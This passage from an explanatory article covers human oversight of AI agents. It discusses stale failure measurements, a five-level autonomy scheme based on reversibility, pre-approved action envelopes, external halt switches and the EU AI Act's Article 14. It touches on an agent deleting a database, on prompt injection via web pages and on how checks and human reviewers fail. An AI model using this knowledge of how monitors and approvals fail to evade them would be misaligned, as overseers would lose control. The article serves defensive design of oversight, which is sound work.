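Airbus could calculate accident rates over ten years because each generation of jets stays in service for decades, but AI companies replace their models every few months. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues add that attackers' methods and researchers' understanding of the models keep changing too. Even a carefully measured miss rate therefore applies only to one version of the check, one version of the agent and the attacks known at the time.

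Ghanem recommends that organisations measure again whenever they change either model, its supplier or its training. This is fairly easy when both the agent and the check are software, because a company can test the new version on the same few hundred dangerous actions. But anyone who learns the test cases can prepare for them, so Ghanem advises keeping them confidential and changing them regularly. Very low failure rates are harder to establish, because each new version would need thousands of failure-free trials of its own.

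Measuring how people perform takes even longer. The Swedish breast-screening trial had to follow women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. If a similar study tested people supervising an AI agent, the agent could be several versions out of date by the time the results arrived.

Some layers stay useful for longer because they don't depend on a model's judgement. Railway's 48-hour delay works the same way whichever model requests the deletion, and a token without permission to delete a database doesn't gain that permission when the agent improves. A company doesn't have to measure again after every release whether these limits work, but they still need review because a more capable agent may find another route to the same harm.

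### Grading actions by what a mistake would cost

Ghanem's July 2026 article includes a scheme for deciding how much an AI system may do by itself. It has five levels of autonomy:

- **Level 0:** a person does the work.
- **Level 1:** the machine proposes an action, and a person decides and acts.
- **Level 2:** the machine acts after a person approves the specific action.
- **Level 3:** the machine acts within limits that a person has set, while people supervise and later check a sample.
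- **Level 4:** the machine acts, and people learn of it afterwards or not at all.

The highest level an action may have depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone can undo it, how urgent the decision is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can influence the information behind the decision. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important factor, because a mistake that someone can undo is only a setback.

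Level 4 is for actions that are harmless, quickly reversible, independently checkable and out of attackers' reach. Level 3 may be used for actions that fail one of these conditions, and for urgent actions that are either reversible or checkable. Level 2 is for harmful or irreversible actions that leave time for review. Level 1 applies when there is no independent check and either the possible harm or the exposure to attackers is high.

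Here is how the rules work for three actions. Ghanem rates only the third, and the other two ratings follow from the rules.

| | Drafting a file | Deleting a live database | Blocking the source of a network attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a mistake | Low | High | Some real users lose access |
| Reversible? | Yes, if earlier versions remain | Only with a backup that works | Yes, if the block expires by itself |
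| Urgent? | No | No | Yes |
| Independent check? | Often none | None on whether the owner wants it | Sometimes |
| Open to attackers? | Only if it uses outside text | Usually not | Yes |
| Highest level | 3 | 1 or 2 | 3 |

**Drafting a file** can usually have level 3, because a draft does little harm until someone uses it. If the file is code that controls who can log in, Ghanem's limit is level 2. If the agent works from web pages where an attacker could have hidden instructions, the draft has neither an independent check nor protection from attackers, so the level falls to 1 and a person decides what to do with it.

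Deleting a live database is seldom urgent, so there is time to ask. It fits the rules for level 2, but also those for level 1, because no software can check whether the owner really wants the data gone. Ghanem does not explain which rule takes priority, and the stricter one seems safer. Level 3 may be enough if the database keeps running for 48 hours after the request, because a mistaken deletion then does little harm as long as somebody notices in time. An untested recovery method should not count, since PocketOS also thought it had backups.

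Blocking an attack often can't wait for a person. Ghanem's solution is an "action envelope", a set of limits that a responsible person approves in advance. Within those limits, the software can block traffic immediately, but every block expires automatically, the rate of new blocks is capped, and people later check a sample. The software may not take any action outside the envelope without approval, even if the action is urgent. The limits matter because an attacker might trick the software into blocking real customers. Disconnecting a live server qualifies for level 3 only if somebody has tested automatic restoration.

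Ghanem leaves three jobs to people, none of which requires them to approve every action. They decide what the system is supposed to do, because a check can show whether work matches a specification, but not whether the specification is right. The barcode scanner at UCSF, for example, couldn't detect an error in the doctor's order. People also answer for the results. Finally, they need a way to halt the system from outside, since an attacker who has corrupted a model may have corrupted every check that runs on it. An independent device can trigger the halt, but a person must decide when it should do so.

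The emphasis on reversibility is the best part of the scheme. Most layers protect only against failures that somebody foresaw, whereas undoing an action can work whatever the cause. That includes the accidents Perrow and Leveson described, in which parts interact in ways nobody expected. But the harm has to become apparent while the action can still be undone, and some actions, such as giving a patient a drug, cannot be undone at all.

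The rest is less certain, because Ghanem reports no experiment. Ghanem predicts that when there are very many actions, checking a sample of limited, mostly reversible ones will catch more errors than asking a person to approve each one. The paid testers who approved 86% of dangerous commands show how weak approval can be. But sampling finds errors only after the actions have been taken and will usually miss a single rare one, so it works best when errors repeat. Ghanem also lets each organisation decide what counts as "low" or "high" harm, so a company that wants more autonomy could call the harm low.

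### Oversight required by law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for choosing job applicants. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which, as Ghanem notes, the Act calls automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

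Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A coding agent like the one at PocketOS would probably not count as high-risk.

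Critics of mandatory oversight worry that it may exist only on paper. A company could give someone the title of overseer and a "stop" button, but assign them more cases than they can examine. Ghanem calls it "theatre" to make people approve things they can't competently evaluate. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, judging by Skitka's experiment with students. The two-person rule could also become a formality, like the Australian nurses' double-checks.

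Article 14 requires effective oversight, and effectiveness can be tested. Ghanem lists conditions for effective oversight, each with something to measure. Reviewers should be able to do the task unaided, have enough time and information, and record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. Their employer should plant errors to measure how many they catch, keep them independent of the team that built the system, and practise halting the system. Article 14 does not specifically require these measurements, so a lot will depend on what regulators accept as proof.

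Counting refusals can reveal that a reviewer isn't checking. Suppose 1% of a machine's proposals are wrong. A careful reviewer has about a 37% chance of finding nothing to refuse in 100 proposals, but only about a 0.004% chance in 1,000. A reviewer who has approved 1,000 in a row is therefore almost certainly missing errors.
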